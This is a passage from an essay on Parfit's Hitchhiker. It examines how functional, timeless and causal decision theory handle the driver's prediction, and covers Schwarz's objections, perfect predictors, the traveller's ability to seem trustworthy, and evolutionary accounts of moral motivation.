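Schwarz also argues that FDT favours refusing blackmail largely because of scenarios in which no threat arrives and nobody refuses anything. Similarly, refusing to pay looks bad for the hitchhiker because of scenarios in which he never reaches the cash machine. Schwarz recommends that defenders of FDT talk only about what would happen if FDT gave a certain output, not about what would happen if the agent performed an act. This helps with the hitchhiker, because "If I refused now, I would still be in town" is true in ordinary English, and "If my reasoning led to refusal, the driver would probably have left me" can be true as well. CDT bases the traveller's choice on the first sentence, and FDT bases it on the second.

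### Does the driver run the traveller's computation?

The second sentence is true only if the driver's judgement depends on the traveller's reasoning. Two calculators working on the same sum clearly have something in common, but a driver looking at the traveller's face isn't computing what the traveller should do at a cash machine.

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) distinguishes cases where two agents use similar decision functions from cases where one agent's decision function is an input to the other's, and puts the hitchhiker's driver in the second group. In his 2010 paper, Yudkowsky argues that a predictor can be reliable without simulating anyone in full. He cites the story of the schoolboy Gauss, who knew that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 without adding them one by one. For a predictor who is usually right, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from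 the agent's computation to the prediction and attaches a probability to it. He calls his reasoning for this "somewhat ad-hoc" and says it will need replacing if someone finds a case where it fails.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the required link "subjunctive dependence", and one of their examples fits the driver well. A scribe writes down whatever a calculator displays. She doesn't need to know arithmetic, but she would write something different if the calculator gave a different answer. Similarly, the traveller does the calculation in the desert, and the driver reads the result from his face.

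This works only if he forecasts his own behaviour accurately. The driver in Yudkowsky and Soares's version detects lies, and a man who sincerely but wrongly expects to pay is not lying. Suppose travellers who will pay and travellers who won't both predict their own behaviour correctly 90% of the time, and she reads their expectations correctly 99% of the time. She then correctly judges what a traveller will do with probability 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.892. Travellers who pay still do far better on average, at $891,108 against $108,000.

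A more serious problem arises if the driver's accuracy has nothing to do with the traveller's reasoning. Suppose she picks up people with wide-set eyes, and in this region such people happen to pay 99% of the time while everyone else refuses 99% of the time. Her predictions are accurate, but the traveller's decision can't change his eyes. Yudkowsky and Soares treat such a link as merely statistical, comparing it to two calculators that both happen to be pink. If his chance of rescue is *r* whatever he decides, paying is worth *r* × $999,000 and refusing is worth *r* × $1,000,000, so under both TDT and FDT he should keep the money.

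The traveller therefore needs to know how much his chance of rescue would change if his reasoning came out differently, because the accuracy figure *p* alone does not settle the case. Since the fare is so small, a slight change is enough. If his chance would be 50.1% as a payer and 50% as a refuser, he should pay. But real evidence about character often leaves it unclear whether his chance would change at all. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* compares modelling another agent to judging it by its reputation. A reputation does record the traveller's earlier decisions, but he made them in other situations. A man who has always paid his debts in front of his neighbours may reason differently in a town where nobody knows him.

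Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for working out which things depend on a computation, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Schwarz thinks the problem is more fundamental. If FDT in fact outputs "pay", then supposing that it outputs "refuse" is supposing a mathematical falsehood, and in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood. One could derive both that the driver leaves the traveller behind and that she rescues him. Yudkowsky and Soares had conceded that they lacked a satisfactory account of such suppositions, but they regarded the difficulty as technical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an open conjecture were false. An FDT agent also needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change.

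Schwarz wonders why FDT doesn't have the agent suppose that he is the kind of person who would choose a given act, which involves no mathematical impossibility. In the hitchhiker's case this supposition gives the same answer, because the driver is judging only him. If he is the kind of person who pays, she probably takes him.

Schwarz's Procreation case is harder for defenders of FDT. A man is deciding whether to have children and knows they would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant having no children, the man would probably not exist, and he values existing even if he is miserable. Under FDT, he should therefore have children. Like the traveller in town, he has to reason as if a fact he already knows, here his own existence, depended on his decision.

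Someone who thinks the traveller should pay can reject this conclusion by denying that the father's decision depends on the son's reasoning. The driver responds to the traveller's thoughts about this particular payment, which is a much closer connection than the one between two relatives who followed the same theory a generation apart. But Schwarz stipulates that the father faced the same choice and used FDT, and if father and son reasoned in the same way, the years between them make no difference under the theory.

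## Whether the story is a fair test

### Does the driver respond to an act or to a theory?

Any decision theory does badly in a problem built to punish it. If a driver gave lifts to everyone except followers of causal decision theory (CDT), those followers would die in the desert, but we would learn nothing from their deaths about how to choose. In the 2012 primer, orthonormal considers this worry about Newcomb's Problem and replies that the problem is fair because the outcome depends only on which act the predictor foresees, not on how the agent arrives at it.

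The primer doesn't apply this criterion to the hitchhiker, but it extends easily. A driver who forecasts payment takes anyone who will pay, whether that person follows timeless decision theory (TDT), feels grateful, or follows CDT and has signed a contract. The stranger in the original story responds to the sincerity of the promise, but the result is the same, because Parfit assumes that the traveller would expect to pay only if he really would.

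Irgy, a commenter on the primer, argued that the flaw lies in the problems and not in CDT, because replacing a losing agent with a winning one also changes the situation the agent faces. In the desert, the driver leaves behind a traveller who would refuse to pay, but takes one who would pay to town. Their results, $0 and $999,000, come from different situations, so they don't show what someone already in town should do. Greene quotes the philosopher David Lewis making the same complaint on behalf of people who take both boxes: "When we made our choices, there were no millions to be had."

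Irgy imagines a God who checks at some point whether you have been perfectly rational, and punches you in the nose if you have. You might plan one small irrational decision to save your nose, but that would be rational, so you get punched anyway. Nobody would revise their theory of rationality because of this. But by orthonormal's criterion the parallel with the hitchhiker fails, because this God responds to rationality itself, while the driver only wants to know whether she will get her money.

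Vladimir Nesov replied more directly that even if an agent can't choose its source code, the behaviour this code produces is still up to the agent. Irgy objected that if an agent is deterministic enough to predict, its code already fixes its behaviour, and it can't change one without the other. Nesov agreed that the agent changes neither, but said it is the part of the deterministic process that settles what the decision is.

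The traveller can't become a different man at the cash machine, but his own deliberation determines whether he is a man who pays, so the payer's success looks less like luck. A causal decision theorist can accept that and still compare only travellers who have reached town. The fairness criterion shows that the story doesn't penalise travellers simply for using causal decision theory, but it doesn't settle which travellers to compare.

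### The man a perfect driver never brings to town

If the driver never makes a mistake, no one who would refuse to pay ever reaches town, and it becomes hard to say what the causal theorist is comparing. *Perfect Predictor*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, adds that it is unclear what the driver is predicting about a man who would always refuse, since he never gets to town. The LessWrong post *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* argues that the problem is logical, because supposing that he is in town contradicts the terms of the story, and anything follows from a contradiction, including both that he pays and that he doesn't.

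A tiny error rate removes the contradiction. In the post's example, someone draws a random number from 1 to 10,000. If the number is 1, the driver takes the traveller whether or not he would pay. Otherwise, the driver predicts perfectly. Even if the number drawn is 120, we can imagine that it was 1 and ask what a refuser would have done in town. With the stakes used here, a man who would refuse can expect 0.0001 × $1,000,000 = $100, while a man who would pay can expect $999,000, so the theories conflict as sharply as before.

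We might therefore treat the perfect driver as the limit of drivers who make fewer and fewer mistakes. The post's author is wary of this, since an agent might reasonably act differently with a perfect predictor than with a very slightly unreliable one. That may matter in other problems, but here CDT recommends refusing and TDT recommends paying however small the error rate gets, so taking the limit seems harmless.

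The post's own solution is to have the driver predict how the traveller would respond to an input, the experience of being in town, rather than what he would do in town. He can have a settled response to that experience even if he will never have it. In the formal version, one procedure turns the traveller's observations into a label for a model of the world, and a second turns the label into an act. The second procedure still returns an act when the label stands for a world that can't exist for him. The author later added that updateless decision theory (UDT) already does something very similar.

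In the comments on orthonormal's primer, scmbradley concluded that perfect predictors are not worth worrying about, because there is something unstable about Omega, the predictor in Newcomb's Problem. Suppose Omega foresees that Smith will take one box and is about to put the million in. Omega then reasons that once the contents are fixed, Smith will be better off taking both boxes and is clever enough to see this. So Omega leaves the box empty, and would do the same for anyone. A1987dM objected that by this logic nobody could ever win in Parfit's Hitchhiker either. scmbradley agreed but did not regard this as a problem.

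The argument assumes the point in dispute. It works only if every clever person does whatever is better for them once the prediction has been made, and someone who follows TDT doesn't. The driver has to predict what the traveller *will* do, which may not be what a causal theorist thinks he *should* do. If the traveller would pay once rescued, a driver who leaves him behind because the traveller would gain by refusing has made a bad prediction.

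Whether anyone could predict people perfectly is a separate question. One commenter proposed scanning a person's brain and simulating it, and A1987dM wondered whether quantum noise in the brain would make the simulation inaccurate. orthonormal answered that people with memory problems tend to repeat "spontaneous" interactions much the same way, which suggests that noise doesn't usually change people's choices.

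Prediction by simulation could even lead CDT to recommend paying. The commenter gRR suggested that an agent facing an infallible Omega might suppose that Omega runs a full simulation of it, and so give itself a 50% chance of being the simulated copy. Likewise, the hitchhiker at the cash machine may be a copy in the driver's head. If he is, paying causes her to rescue the original, which is worth $999,000. If he is the original, paying costs him $1,000. At even odds, paying causes an average gain of $499,000. orthonormal replied that this works only if the copy cares what happens to the original, and only if the predictor actually simulates the agent, which a driver reading a face does not.

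### How well could a stranger read him?

If the driver is fallible, the hitchhiker may also be able to seem trustworthy without being so, which the story seems designed to exclude. Parfit discusses this possibility in connection with mutual agreements, in which everyone gains if all keep their promises but each person loses by keeping his own. If people are known never to do what is worse for themselves, others will shut them out of such agreements. Some philosophers had concluded that it is in a person's interest to become trustworthy. Parfit objects that it may be more in his interest to *appear* trustworthy and remain self-interested. Someone who manages this joins the agreements, keeps most of his promises to protect his reputation, and breaks those he can break in secret.

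Parfit then sets this objection aside and supposes that everyone is transparent, because he wants to show that an argument he rejects fails even on the terms most favourable to it. The argument is that keeping a promise must be rational, even when doing so is worse for us, if it is in our interest to believe that it is rational. Total transparency is a simplifying assumption, though Parfit does say that many people can't lie convincingly, that all of us are transparent to some degree, and that cheap and accurate lie detectors might one day make transparency more common.

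The larger the fare, the less convincing a liar the traveller needs to be. Suppose the driver takes 95% of the travellers who would pay. At a fare of $1,000 they average $949,050, so a man who hides his intention to refuse does better only if he fools her more than 94.9% of the time, almost as often as she believes an honest man. At a fare of $600,000, payers average only $380,000, so even a mediocre liar who fools her 39% of the time comes out ahead. Pretending therefore fails in the usual version largely because the fare is so small that even a slightly transparent liar does worse than a man who would pay.

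Greene thinks situations structured like Parfit's Hitchhiker are common, because other people only need to predict us a little better than chance when the stakes are so unequal. His examples include tenure, marriage, parole and security clearances. In each case someone gives us a large benefit based on a prediction of what we will do later.

These examples show that such forecasts matter, but they don't closely match the desert case. A spouse can leave, and a parole board can send a man back to prison, so people in these positions usually have causal reasons to behave as others predicted, and CDT often recommends the same action as its rivals. The forecasts also rest on years of records and acquaintance, whereas the driver has a few minutes with a stranger.

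Greene has a better example, in which one person plays both parts. You normally run four laps of a park but can't face it today, so you make a deal with yourself to run only three. The deal motivates you only if you believe you will stop after three, but you know that once you have run three, a fourth will seem the best thing to do. You predict that you will break the deal, so you lose heart and stay at home. The stakes are trivial, but the structure matches the hitchhiker's, with the three laps corresponding to the rescue and the extra lap to the fare you would save by refusing to pay. Nobody enforces the deal, and most people find it hard to fool themselves about what they will do in an hour.

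### Paying because he wants to

Most people who imagine themselves in town feel they ought to pay, but this may be because they value honesty or gratitude, not because of their views about predictors. If breaking his promise would make the traveller feel as bad as losing $2,000, refusing leaves him with the equivalent of $998,000 and paying leaves him with $999,000, so under CDT he should pay. A 5% chance that word gets around and costs him $40,000 in business has the same effect, as does a large enough fine.

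The usual reply is that the story rules out motives such as honour by making the traveller selfish. That assumption is legitimate for working out what each theory implies. It is less helpful to someone who cites the feeling that the traveller should pay as evidence for TDT, because readers can't set aside their own sense of honour on request.

A LessWrong debate in 2010 was about where that sense comes from. In *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, the driver is Omega, who never errs and rescues you only if you will give it one cent afterwards. The post compares two explanations of why a survivor pays. In the first, he places some value on Omega's getting the money. In the second, he values only his own benefit, but he decides in a way that can get him through a "Parfitian filter", a situation that only people who would pay survive. Both explanations predict the same payment,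 and the post favors the second because it doesn't need the odd assumption that anyone cares about enriching Omega.

The post extends this to human evolution. Natural selection plays the part of Omega, and parents who make great sacrifices to care for their children are like travellers who pay. Our ancestors would not have left descendants if they had withheld that care. On this account, moral feelings are what it feels like to recognise that an act is worth doing even though it will cause no future benefit to oneself.

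A commenter called Perplexed replied that evolution is more likely to have shaped our values than our decision theory. In Perplexed's version of the story, the driver isn't omniscient but judges from the traveller's body language that his promise to pay is probably sincere. The traveller pays in town because breaking the promise would feel worse than losing the money. On this account, natural selection has made us bad at lying and averse to breaking our word, and textbook economics can explain the payment given those traits. Likewise, parents simply care about their children. Perplexed left open whether AIs need a new decision theory, but thought that explaining human moral behaviour did not require one.

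The two explanations are harder to tell apart in the original story than in other cases. Suppose a driver rescues anyone who promises to pay, without trying to judge whether he will. An honest man pays the driver in town, but a selfish man who follows TDT keeps the money, since his rescue didn't depend on what he would do. In the post's own version, Omega and the traveller never speak. There the selfish follower of TDT pays, while a man who cares only about keeping promises refuses, since he has made none. People who tip a waiter they will never see again behave more like the honest man, because the meal is over and the service can't have depended on a forecast of the tip. This favours Perplexed's explanation, at least for ordinary decency.

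The comparison with evolution is also loose. The driver predicts whether this traveller will pay, whereas natural selection only preserves what worked for earlier generations. A parent's decision today affects whether his ancestors cared for their children only if he and they used the same reasoning, and that assumption is doubtful in Schwarz's Procreation case too. Selection would also favour an organism that could look trustworthy without paying, just as Parfit's deceiver does better than an honest man. Perplexed's argument therefore works only if our poor lying evolved alongside our honesty.

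Still, giving the traveller better motives doesn't always remove the conflict between the theories. Greene imagines a traveller who wants only to do the most good and would put the money to more benevolent use than the driver would. Once in town, he too serves his aims best by keeping it, and a driver who foresees this leaves him in the desert. The same can happen to the honest man if the driver asks for enough money. Suppose breaking his word feels as bad as losing $5,000, and the driver asks for $50,000. Refusing in town would leave him with the equivalent of $995,000 and paying with $950,000, so under CDT he should refuse, and a driver who foresees this won't give him a lift.
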